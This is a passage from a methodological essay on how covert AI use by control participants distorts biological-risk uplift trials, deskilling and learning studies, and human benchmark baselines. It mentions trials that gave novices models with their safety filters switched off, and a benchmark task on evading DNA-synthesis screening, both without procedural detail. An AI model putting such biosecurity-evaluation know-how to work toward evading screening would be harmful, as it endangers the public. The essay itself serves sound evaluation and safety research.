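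A report on any trial with a group that is meant to work without AI should include:

- **The rule.** Give the exact words that participants read, and say whether autocomplete, translation and AI search summaries broke it.
- **The safeguards.** Describe what the researchers did to prevent AI use in each group, including any blocked sites or search engines. (*STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests such restrictions for biology trials.)
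- **The detection method.** State the threshold for flagging someone, the error rates if anyone has measured them, and what the method can't see, such as phones.
- **The number of violators in each group.** Say how many people the researchers checked, and count outside AI use in the treatment group as well.
- **The results with and without the violators.** Present the intention-to-treat effect first, then the complier average effect with its assumptions, or bounds if there is no good estimate of uptake.

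The comparison without violators can reveal a problem with the main result but should not replace it. If leaving out a few people changes the conclusion, either the violators were unusual or the result was already fragile.

The researchers should settle all of this before they see any results. Someone who knows the scores can move a threshold from 75 words to 50, or decide that a doubtful case was innocent, until the effect looks right. *Guidance for biostatisticians on their essential contributions to clinical and translational research* asks reviewers to check that a protocol specifies who counts as having followed it, how the researchers will measure this and what they will do with everyone else. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that a protocol should give examples of violations and that the people who judge them should not know which group a participant was in. That is difficult when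 AI use is a violation in only one group, but the judges can at least work without seeing the scores.

If the weaker controls were the ones who cheated, the hospital could report the results briefly: "Access to the chatbot raised grades by 6 points. All 100 treated doctors used AI, as did 20 of the 100 controls, against the rules. The estimated effect on doctors who use AI only when given access is 7.5 points. Excluding the 20 controls who used AI gives a difference of 5.6 points between the groups."

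## Judging a biological-risk uplift trial

AI developers use biological-risk uplift trials to help decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions. Tests of the model alone aren't enough to decide this. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). But it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

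Covert AI use in the control group lowers the measured uplift, which biases decisions towards leaving the safeguards as they are. Anyone judging a trial that found little or no uplift therefore has to ask how much covert use would overturn the result, and whether that much is plausible.

### The Active Site trial

The virus-workflow trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the research organization Active Site, is the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants came to the laboratory five days a week. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it.

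All participants first took four hours of training in using LLMs. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

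Besides blocking LLMs on the controls' laptops and the laboratory's network, the researchers took several other precautions against contamination:

- The study provided smartphones as well as laptops.
- The block also covered AI summaries in search results.
- Email and messaging were blocked too, and participants could read online forums but not post on them.
- The two groups worked in separate rooms.
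- Software recorded which applications and websites people used.
- The rules forbade participants to study the tasks at home, with or without AI.

Participants earned hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol. If completing it meant staying to the end of the study rather than succeeding at the tasks, the bonus gave the control group no reason to cheat.

The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five controls (6.6%) achieved. The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the controls succeeded. The LLM group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and more people in the LLM group than in the control group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate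 steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* calls the overall pattern a positive trend. That is fair, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

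In the exit survey, 65 controls said they had never used AI, two said they had used it once, two said they had used it in up to a quarter of sessions, and seven gave no answer. The published question was whether participants had "ever" used an AI tool during the study, with no mention of the tasks. Taken literally, the answers would mean that 94% of the controls who replied didn't use a chatbot for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, which is hard to believe of a group made up mostly of undergraduates. They probably thought the question was about help with the tasks, but each of them had to decide what counted as help. Someone who had asked a chatbot to explain a technical term one evening could have answered either way.

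### Could contamination explain the null result?

The controls' behavior cannot explain the LLM group's low success rate. Only 5.2% of that group completed the core tasks. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4% of the LLM group and 18.8% of the controls would do so. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27% for the LLM group and 12% for the controls. The tasks were harder than expected, and few novices completed them with mid-2025 models.

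The comparison between the groups is less secure. Excluding the four controls who admitted using AI changed no conclusion, but with only nine successes in the whole trial, it could hardly have changed the conclusion about the main outcome. In the worst case, all four would have been among the five controls who succeeded. Excluding them would leave one success among 72 controls, or 1.4%, and the LLM group's rate would be almost four times as high. Even then, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 20% of the time if LLMs made no difference, so the result would still not be significant.

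The cell-growing task is a better test because 95 people succeeded at it. The success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher in the LLM group than in the control group. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if LLMs had no effect, was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If just one of the 42 successful controls had secretly used a chatbot and would have failed without it, the p-value without that cheating would have been about 0.04, and the trial could have reported a significant benefit on this task. The difference would have risen only to 14.9 points, so its size is a better guide than whether it was statistically significant.

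Hong and colleagues also report a "per-protocol" analysis, in which the benefit on this task is significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This analysis selects people mainly by attendance, keeping the 128 who came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions, so it would still include a control participant who attended every session and consulted ChatGPT every night.

The ratio formula gives the amount of contamination needed to hide a larger effect in the pooled estimate. The percentages in the table are shares of controls with the full benefit of AI. They are rough because the pooled estimate combines tasks with very different success rates.

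| True increase in success | Contamination needed for the trial to measure 1.42-fold | Contamination needed for the true increase to lie within the trial's 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 41% | None |
| 3-fold | 56% | 7% |
| 5-fold | 63% | 23% |

A true doubling would have been measured as 1.42 only if the number of controls who got AI's full benefit was about eight times the number who admitted any AI use. Contamination on that scale is implausible in a trial with these precautions. But the last column shows that even a much smaller amount would weaken the trial's claim to have ruled out large effects.

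Several details suggest that covert users gained little. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Within the LLM group, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence, since the heaviest users may have been the people who were struggling. But if eight weeks of open access made little difference, a few questions in the evening probably helped even less. Controls who cheated would also usually have had ordinary chatbots with the safety filters on.

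Other details suggest that cheating was tempting. Participants in the control group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them during the trial, and the researchers had trained them all to use one.

The safeguards were weaker outside the laboratory than inside it. The researchers could not enforce the ban on home study, and they do not say whether participants could bring their own phones to sessions. Friends in different groups could also talk after work. The browsing records provide a partial check, because a control participant who asked for the right materials without having searched for them probably learned about them somewhere else.

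Contamination may have made a modest benefit look slightly smaller, but low statistical power is a simpler explanation for the null result. Even if nobody had cheated, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, given the success rate among controls.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The study by Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, had weaker safeguards and found a much larger effect. Its participants solved biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The problems came from eight benchmarks, and two cohorts of novices worked on them:

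- Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each of them alternated between working with LLMs and working without them.
- Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did long coding tasks. Most of them did one task, either with LLMs or without.

The study's 4.16-fold gain in accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. The LLM group did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, for which the researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, the controls scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53).

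The researchers could track LLM use only on their own platform. They argue that cheating elsewhere was unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were on-site staff, paid by the hour with no bonus.

That argument considers only money, but controls might also have used an LLM out of habit or frustration. Several wrote that one would have made their task much easier. The argument also applies only to the cohort of ten. The 47 programmers were paid by the hour too, at $50, but the researchers do not describe them as on-site staff. Nor does the argument cover accidental use. Controls had to choose the "Web" tab when they searched to avoid Google's AI summaries, and anyone who forgot would have seen AI output.

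The alternating design also allows spillover within a single person. A participant who learns a concept from an LLM on one task can use it on the next, when they are supposed to be a control, and no monitoring software would detect this.

The controls' low scores show that contamination can't have been extensive. On a test of practical virology knowledge, they averaged 0.051, while the LLM group averaged 0.277. Even if every honest control had scored zero, at most about 18% (0.051 / 0.277) of the control attempts could have had the full benefit of an LLM.

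Contamination would only have hidden part of the uplift, so the main doubts about this study come from other problems. Participants knew which condition they were in, and those working without an LLM may have given up sooner, which would exaggerate the benefit. Six of the eight benchmarks also rely on answers from the same ten people. A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online. The researchers ended data collection early for one of these benchmarks and asked people not to look at the answers for the other.

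### Why contamination does not reconcile the two results

Hidden cheating by controls probably does not explain why the Active Site trial failed to show LLMs roughly tripling novices' success. By the ratio formula, about 58% of its controls would have needed the full benefit of an LLM to reduce a 3.4-fold increase to 1.42-fold. Even that would not explain the low completion rate in the LLM group. Contamination would also have made the Scale AI and SecureBio result too small, so removing it from both studies could leave the gap between them as wide as before.

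The difference between the tasks explains the gap better. When the answer is text, an LLM can supply all of it. On most of the benchmarks in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best LLM alone outscored novices using LLMs. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the steps by hand and notice when something goes wrong. The models in the Active Site trial also often gave wrong details about which materials to use, and novices could not easily spot the errors.

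Together, the two results suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave novices much of the knowledge they lacked but little of the practical skill. A developer should not pick the more convenient result, or assume that either holds for the far stronger models of late 2026. Even at the time, Hong and colleagues warned that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk.

### Smaller and earlier trials

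*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The researchers kept participants apart and watched them work, which makes covert AI use during a session unlikely. Participants could still consult a chatbot overnight.

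On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. In a control group of five, one person covertly using AI would contaminate 20% of the group.

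Experts also helped participants who got stuck, including controls. This weakens the comparison much as contamination does, because it gives controls help that a person working alone would not have. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure separated the groups poorly because most controls could complete it.

The researchers conclude that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how people use AI rather than on statistical significance. Observation in preliminary sessions did reveal a problem that a success rate would have missed. A version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But developers deciding on safeguards also need to know how much a model helps, and ten participants are too few to measure that.

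Hong and colleagues class two earlier studies, by OpenAI and the research organization RAND in 2024, with work on planning and finding information through text. Such studies are cheaper and safer than laboratory trials, but many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* considered written planning a highly dubious stand-in for a real threat. Written planning tasks are also especially vulnerable to contamination, because a control participant with a phone can get nearly the whole answer from a chatbot.

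Developers also run their own trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic tested novices with its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models and found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Covert AI use in the control group would not undermine that decision, though it could have undermined a finding of little uplift.

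### What a trial means for a safety threshold

A developer might promise to strengthen its safeguards unless a trial can rule out a three-fold increase in novices' success. The upper limit on the increase in the Active Site trial was 2.62, so a model with that result would pass. If the four controls who admitted using AI got its full benefit, the corrected limit would be about 2.9 and the model would still pass. If the seven controls who gave no answer also got the full benefit, the limit would be about 3.6 and the model would fail.

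That is close to a worst case, because two of the four said they had used AI only once and some of the seven had left the study. But it shows that a decision can depend on a few people who never filled in a form. A developer should therefore compare its threshold with an upper limit that allows for plausible contamination. An allowance of 5–15% is reasonable for a trial in which participants go home between sessions, and here it would raise the limit to between 2.9 and 3.7.

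Contamination also limits how large an effect a trial can detect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of five-fold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If a fifth of the controls in that repeat had the full benefit of AI, the trial could not be expected to show five-fold uplift, however capable the model was.

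The forecasters' estimates of biological risk also converged after they saw the Active Site results and one another's forecasts. A trial, or an error in its control group, can therefore influence expert opinion well beyond the company that commissioned the trial.

One objection is that all these trials study the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts will come sooner than help for novices and matters more for the most extreme risks. If so, even a novice trial whose controls never used AI could be falsely reassuring. A trial with experts would answer the objection, but it would be harder to keep its controls from using AI. Scientists who already rely on AI may refuse to give it up for weeks, as METR's programmers did, or may keep using it out of habit.

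### What developers' reports often leave out

The scored criteria in the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* cover only benchmarks, in which a model answers questions by itself. An appendix gives only provisional guidance on uplift trials. A report can therefore meet every scored criterion without disclosing whether the control group in an uplift trial used AI.

The appendix recommends monitoring participants' devices, reporting what the researchers did to prevent rule-breaking, and documenting notable cases of it. It also suggests performance bonuses, because a real attacker would be highly motivated, but notes that bonuses may tempt participants to cheat. The Active Site trial and the written part of the Scale AI and SecureBio study seem to have put honest controls ahead of matching an attacker's motivation. That is usually the better choice for a trial whose results may be reassuring,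 though less motivated participants may also use the AI less effectively.

The standard criticizes developers' reports for frequently omitting basic details of method. It cites Anthropic's Claude 4 trial as a valuable test that may be less useful if outsiders can't examine how it was done. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard to assess three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gives the human expert baseline in the Gemini report as one example of where more information would help readers.

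Developers sometimes have a good reason to withhold details, since a full description of a dangerous task could help someone carry it out. For such cases, *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. But security doesn't justify withholding the number of control participants who used a chatbot, because that number wouldn't help an attacker.

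### Questions to ask of any such trial

1. **What could controls do when they were not being watched?** Blocked networks and study laptops don't cover evenings, personal phones or conversations with people in the other group.
2. **What exactly did the researchers ask controls about AI use, and how many did not answer?** A report that gives only the number of admissions makes contamination look lower than it may have been.
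3. **How many of the people who admitted using AI succeeded at the task?** When successes are rare, this matters more than their share of the group.
4. **Did the treatment group have the model without its safety filters?** If the filters were on, the trial may understate what someone who gets around them could do.
5. **Did anyone help participants who got stuck?** Help from staff can raise the controls' success rate as effectively as a chatbot.
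6. **What baseline did the controls represent?** "No AI" and "the best AI already available" answer different questions about risk.
7. **How large an effect could the trial have missed?** The calculation should use the success rate the controls actually achieved, not the one the researchers expected, and should allow for contamination.
8. **What result would have led to stronger safeguards, and did the developer say so in advance?** Otherwise it can decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable.
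9. **Does the report give absolute success rates, with the number of people in each group?** A four-fold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% or from 20% to 80%. In the Active Site trial, the risk ratio for the main outcome was 0.79, which might suggest that LLMs made novices slightly worse. The counts, 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, show that one more success in the LLM group would have made the two rates almost equal.

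## Judging a study of deskilling or learning

Unlike biological-risk trials, which test people while they have AI, studies of deskilling and learning test them after they have lost it. One group practises with AI and the control group without it, and then both take the same unaided test. A lower score in the AI group points to deskilling, and a higher one means that AI helped people learn.

Covert AI use can spoil the control group's practice or the final test. Participants may also use AI outside the study, before it begins or between the practice and the test.

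### Three points of entry

Suppose that without covert AI use, the controls would average 70 on the unaided test and the AI group 60, so practising with AI lowers the average score by 10 points. Controls who secretly practise with AI learn no more than the AI group and score 60. Anyone who uses AI during the test scores 90.

| Who uses AI covertly | Control average | AI group average | Measured loss from AI |
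|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 30% of controls, in practice | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| 30% of the AI group, in the test | 70 | 69 | 1 |
| 30% of both groups, in the test | 76 | 69 | 7 |
| 30% of controls in practice and 30% of the AI group in the test | 67 | 69 | −2 |
| 30% of controls, in the test | 76 | 60 | 16 |

When people in the control group use AI during practice, the measured effect is smaller than the true one, whether AI harms learning or helps it. Researchers can correct for this as they would in any other trial.

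Cheating in the test is more dangerous because it favours whichever group does more of it. Extra cheating by the AI group makes a study understate deskilling and overstate learning. For example, suppose people score 60 unaided after practising with AI, 70 after practising without it, and 90 if they cheat. If a third of the AI group cheats and no controls do, both groups average 70 and the loss disappears. Above a third, AI appears to improve people's unaided skill. Even equal cheating hides part of the loss, because cheaters in both groups score 90. Dividing the difference in scores by the gap in uptake doesn't correct the error and can magnify it, because being in the AI group may affect scores through cheating as well as through practice.

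AI use outside the study can bias the result in either direction. Controls who study the topic with a chatbot before a delayed test become more like the AI group. But if people in the AI group keep using the chatbot at home, the delayed test measures the effect of that habit as well as the effect of the practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Because the test was a surprise, students couldn't use AI to prepare for it, but both groups could still have used chatbots during the 45 days.

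Fan still recommends delayed tests, because how well people perform right after practice is a poor predictor of what they will retain. For a study of students' everyday AI use, Fan would plan to detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (SD), rather than the about 0.4 seen in trials, partly because students use other tools outside the study.

### Why the AI group may cheat more

In the example, using AI in the test raises the score of someone in the AI group by 30 points, but a control's by only 20. People in the AI group have also just spent the practice period asking a chatbot for help, and they may keep doing so out of habit, as frequent ChatGPT users on Prolific seem to.

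The most direct evidence comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the computer labs allowed AI and half forbade it. Everyone then took a short test that allowed no outside help. Proctors caught 2.9% of controls cheating on the test and another 2.0% admitted it later, for a total of 4.9%. The total was 12.6 percentage points higher in the AI group, even though two proctors watched each lab.

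In a March 2026 draft, Contractor and Reyes suggested that exposure to AI may erode compliance with rules against it. Convenience is a simpler explanation, since each student in the AI group had a browser tab open with ChatGPT already logged in, while controls had Google. The experiment can't separate the effects of habit and convenience, and it counted any forbidden help, not only AI. Researchers could remove the difference in convenience by moving both groups to identical, locked-down screens for the test.

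The cheating matters because the study found that AI improved learning. The AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the controls, who averaged 56.3% correct. Contractor and Reyes multiply the extra cheating (12.6 points) by the difference in scores between cheaters and others (17.4 points) and estimate that cheating explains at most 2.2 points of the gain, or about a third. The remaining 4.5 points would not be statistically significant with the same margin of error.

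However, the AI group was still significantly ahead, by 5.1 points, on a new unaided test about a week later. Both groups also had to write essays without AI in that session, and a text detector flagged equal shares of their writing, so there is no sign that the AI group was still cheating more. Only 5% of students had looked up anything about their topic between the two tests. The delayed test is therefore better evidence of learning than the immediate one.

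### Keeping AI out of the controls' practice

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. In the first pilot, 35% of controls used AI anyway. In the second, Shen and Tamkin warned participants more explicitly, and about 25% still used it. Participants used AI in the quiz as well as the practice. Both rates are far above the figure of about 9% that researchers found in monitored studies on Prolific in 2025. Chatbots help a great deal with programming, and Shen and Tamkin had recruited only people who had already tried AI coding assistants.

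The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, which allowed screen recording. In two pilots of 20 people each, the recordings showed no AI use by the control group, or by anyone during the quiz. The move changed both the participants and the monitoring, so it is unclear which change made the difference, and screen recording would not catch AI use on a phone. Running pilots was well worthwhile because it revealed the problem before the main trial.

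That trial had 52 participants, each paid a flat $150. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the controls 67%. Contamination at the rate of the second pilot could have hidden much of this difference. Covert users in the first pilot had copied the instructions into an AI tool and pasted back the results. In the main trial, the four people who had AI write all their code averaged only 39%. If a quarter of the controls had done the same, the control average would have fallen to 60% and the gap from 17 points to 10. The dilution formula would have predicted a gap of about 13, because it assumes that covert users learn as much as the average person in the AI group. People who use AI secretly may prefer to have it do the whole task, which seems to be among the worst ways to learn. (Four people are very few, though, and they may have been weaker programmers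 to begin with.)

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues used a simpler safeguard in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (published in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*) by giving the control group no devices. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, the teacher reviewed the material, then students practised and took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with textbooks and notes alone, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. A teacher and a member of staff made sure that students with laptops used only the assigned tool.

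| Practice condition | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, relative to the controls. Five of the roughly 200 class sessions did not follow their assigned condition, for instance because laptops arrived late. Bastani and colleagues kept these sessions in the main analysis under their assigned conditions, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. So few departures can have diluted the measured effect only slightly.

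Practice and exam took place in the same session, so students had no chance to consult a chatbot in between. But this meant the exam could not measure what they remembered a month later. The sessions also reviewed topics from earlier lessons, so some students in the control group may already have used ChatGPT for homework on them. Students' own impressions could not have replaced the exam, because those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

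At Middlebury, keeping AI out of the control group was harder because the controls had computers and internet access. Contractor and Reyes planned to hold the two groups' sessions in separate buildings. Students put their phones away, proctors recorded violations on seating charts, and the software saved periodic snapshots of the essays. About 68% of the AI group used AI, and almost none of the controls did. Dividing the 6.7-point gain by this difference in use gives an estimated gain of 10 points for students who use AI when allowed to, but it also raises the contribution of cheating from 2.2 points to 3.3.

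The researchers could read ChatGPT logs only for the AI group, so the low figure for controls depends on proctors and on students' honesty. The text detector Pangram flagged 12.8% of the controls' writing as AI-generated. Contractor and Reyes attribute this to some mixture of covert use, false alarms and students who write like a chatbot. Among students who openly had AI do the work for them, the detector flagged 54% of the text. If all the flagged text in the control group came from students who did the same, about a quarter of the controls would have cheated. Two proctors are unlikely to have missed that many, so much of the flagged text was probably the students' own.

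Covert use doesn't explain why this study found a gain when the other two found losses. Extra cheating by the AI groups in those studies would have made the losses look smaller, and cheating accounts for only part of the gain at Middlebury. The difference more likely comes from how people used the AI. The Turkish students' most common message was "What is the answer?", while 57% of the AI group at Middlebury asked for explanations. Fan finds the same pattern across other trials, but notes that none of them randomized how people used the AI. Stronger students may just be more inclined to ask for explanations.

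### Spillover between classmates

In *Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions*, Mata, Meyer and Page (2026) looked for spillover in a large introductory chemistry course at Georgia State University. The treatment was a chatbot that texted students reminders, encouragement and practice quizzes, and answered their questions. In spring 2024 the researchers randomized individual students in one lecture section and whole laboratory groups in another. That autumn they randomized individuals in three more sections.

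Any control student who asked for the chatbot could have it, but none asked in two semesters. Most had probably never heard of it, since only 10% of the controls surveyed (five students) knew it existed. Lack of interest is an unlikely reason, because over 90% of the treated students who answered a survey wanted the course to keep the chatbot.

Even so, 30% of treated students said in the survey that they had shared the chatbot's messages or their content with classmates. If each of them told one person, and they shared equally with treated and control students, the implied spillover is about 15%. If each told two, it could be 30%. Only one control student reported receiving anything, but students may not have known that a classmate's tip came from a chatbot.

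The absence of crossover is also weaker evidence than it seems that control students didn't use AI, because the researchers tracked access only to their own chatbot. Their records would not show a control student asking ChatGPT to explain a chemistry problem.

Mata and colleagues conclude that they should keep randomizing individuals. With no contamination, that design could detect an effect as small as 0.13 SD, compared with 0.25 SD if they randomized laboratory groups. Even if 30% of controls got the full benefit of the chatbot, the individual design could detect 0.19 SD. Contamination would have to reach about half the controls before randomizing groups gave more power.

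This reasoning is sound for testing whether the chatbot has any effect, but less useful for measuring how large the effect is, since with 30% spillover a true effect of 0.20 SD would appear as 0.14 SD. Spillover also harms a study of deskilling in another way, because a control student who copies a classmate's AI-written solution misses the practice that the control group is meant to provide.

### A study with no randomized control group

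Some evidence of deskilling comes from workplaces that introduced AI for everyone. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found patterns consistent with deskilling among endoscopists after routine exposure to AI. The study had no randomized control group, so no controls could secretly use AI. But the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed over the same period.

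Covert use can still affect a before-and-after comparison. If the supposedly unaided work done afterwards includes some AI help, a loss of skill will look smaller than it is. Covert use is less likely in colonoscopy than in office work, because a doctor can't easily consult a chatbot while examining a patient. Comparing the doctors with colleagues at hospitals that had not yet introduced AI would help rule out other causes of a decline, provided those colleagues really were working without it.

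### Controls who arrive already changed

Even if controls comply perfectly during a study, their earlier AI use can still affect the results. When the Middlebury experiment took place, over 80% of students there already used AI, and its controls went without it for only an hour. If AI use in the preceding years had weakened their unaided skills, as METR suspects may happen to programmers, their results did not show how people who hadn't used AI would have performed.

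*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this is happening in mathematics. It compares two kinds of problem using ten years of data from ALEKS, an online learning platform. Students can paste word problems into a chatbot, but graph problems require them to read and manipulate a graph on the page. A general decline in ability or effort should affect both.

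In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems. The drop was 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. On college placement tests, time on word problems fell only when nobody was supervising.

In the placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision (95% interval 2% to 44%) but rose by 85% without it. For a student who would once have got 60% of the word problems right, that means about 53% with a supervisor present and 74% without one. Anyone who looked only at the unsupervised tests would have concluded that students' knowledge was improving.

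Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe AI use, and their data on study time and test results come from different groups of students. The estimate for supervised tests uses only 6,698 answers. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. But it is hard to think of a cause other than AI use that would lower scores under supervision, raise them without it, and do both mainly on problems students can paste into a chatbot.

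A decline of this kind makes uplift look larger. Suppose people scored 60 without AI in 2022 and score 53 today, and a chatbot brings them to 80 in either year. The measured uplift grows from 20 points to 27, although the chatbot is no better. The 27-point figure is the right one for a manager who wants to know what today's staff would lose without AI, while someone who wants to know how much AI has added to what people could do before chatbots should use the 20-point figure.

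In a deskilling study, the same decline hides the effect. If regular users have already lost most of the skill they will ever lose, another hour of practice with AI will make little difference to them. A study that recruits only regular users and finds no gap between its groups has therefore shown that one more hour does little harm, but not that years of use are harmless.

### Telling lost skill from added help

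The most direct check is to give today's controls, under supervision, a test that similar people took before 2023. In the example, researchers would see from the old average of 60 that 7 of the 27 points come from lost skill. But schooling and the mix of people taking a test have also changed since then, so researchers also need to compare results on a skill that AI can't easily replace, such as solving the graph problems in ALEKS. Such skills are becoming harder to find as chatbots learn to read images and operate web pages.

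Researchers can also compare heavy AI users with light users who have similar education and experience. If lost skill inflates uplift, the heavy users should score lower without AI. However, people who avoid AI may differ in other ways, and there are fewer of them every year. At Middlebury, prior experience with AI made no systematic difference to the learning gain, but this is a weak test because so many of the students used AI. Children can't replace adults who have never used AI as a comparison group, even if the youngest show no change in study time.

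Asking people about their past AI use is unreliable too. Rismanchian and colleagues mention a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Chat histories that participants agree to share would be better evidence.

Another option is to study a skill that participants have never had and so can't have lost, such as using an obscure programming library or understanding an unfamiliar scientific topic. Participants can still differ in general habits, such as persistence. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, AI help made people less persistent in later tasks without it.

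Fan recommends measuring unaided skill directly at the start of a study, which is good practice but shows only how skilled people are now. To find out whether they have lost skill, researchers could have both heavy and light AI users practise without AI for several weeks before a trial. If the heavy users' unaided scores rose more than the light users', and their measured uplift then shrank more, part of their original uplift probably came from AI making up for skill they had lost.

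## Judging a human-performance baseline

Benchmark developers also need people who work without AI, so that they can compare an AI system's results with human results. Human baselines can measure how many answers experts or laypeople get right, how long people take to finish a task, or how closely people's judgements match one another's and a model's. Covert AI use distorts each of these measures differently.

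| What the baseline measures | Usual effect of covert AI use | Conclusion it can make false | Conclusion it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Human scores rise | The model is no better than experts | The model clearly beats experts |
| Time | Human times fall | The model can do only short tasks | The model can do tasks at least this long |
| Agreement | Human labels move towards the model's | The model judges as people do | The model and people disagree |

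### Accuracy

Suppose experts answer 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly without AI, and a model answers 70%. If 30% of the experts submit the model's answers as their own, the expert average rises to 56% and the model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 14. Copying the tested model can't put the experts ahead, because a weighted average of 50% and 70% can't exceed 70%.

Covert AI use can reverse the result of comparing a model with experts if the experts correct the AI's mistakes or use a better model than the one under test. Suppose the model under test scores 55% and unaided experts average 50%. If 30% of the experts secretly use a newer model and score 80%, the expert average rises to 59%, and the model under test appears to fall short of experts. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches expert level could then wrongly conclude that this model has not reached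 it.

Covert AI use can lower the human score on tasks that AI does badly. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how structurally novel a model's writing is and compares it with descriptions by people on Prolific. If AI writing is less novel than human writing, each AI-written response in the human sample makes people look more like models. The researchers discarded two responses from the human sample because markdown formatting and unusual subheadings suggested that an LLM had written them. This check would miss people who removed such formatting from an AI-written answer.

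In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) took more precautions. Their benchmark has three biology tasks that combine laboratory knowledge with programming: designing DNA fragments, disguising a DNA sequence from suppliers' screening, and programming a laboratory robot. They recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python, gave them up to five hours per task, and paid $200 for each completed task. They told them not to use AI, checked screenshots taken by the freelancing platform Upwork, and compared the submissions with answers from AI models.

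Both checks are imperfect, since screenshots don't show phone use and a correct human answer may resemble a model's simply because both are correct. But covert AI use can't explain the main result, that every model tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. On the robot task, nine experts averaged 0.20 out of 1, while two models scored 1.00. If some of those experts had secretly used AI, unaided experts would be even further behind.

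Covert AI use can more easily change the result when the model and the humans score closer together. On the screening task, Claude Sonnet 4 was at the 54th percentile of 13 experts, so six of them did at least as well. If one of those six had used AI and would have scored below the model without it, the model should have been at the 62nd percentile.
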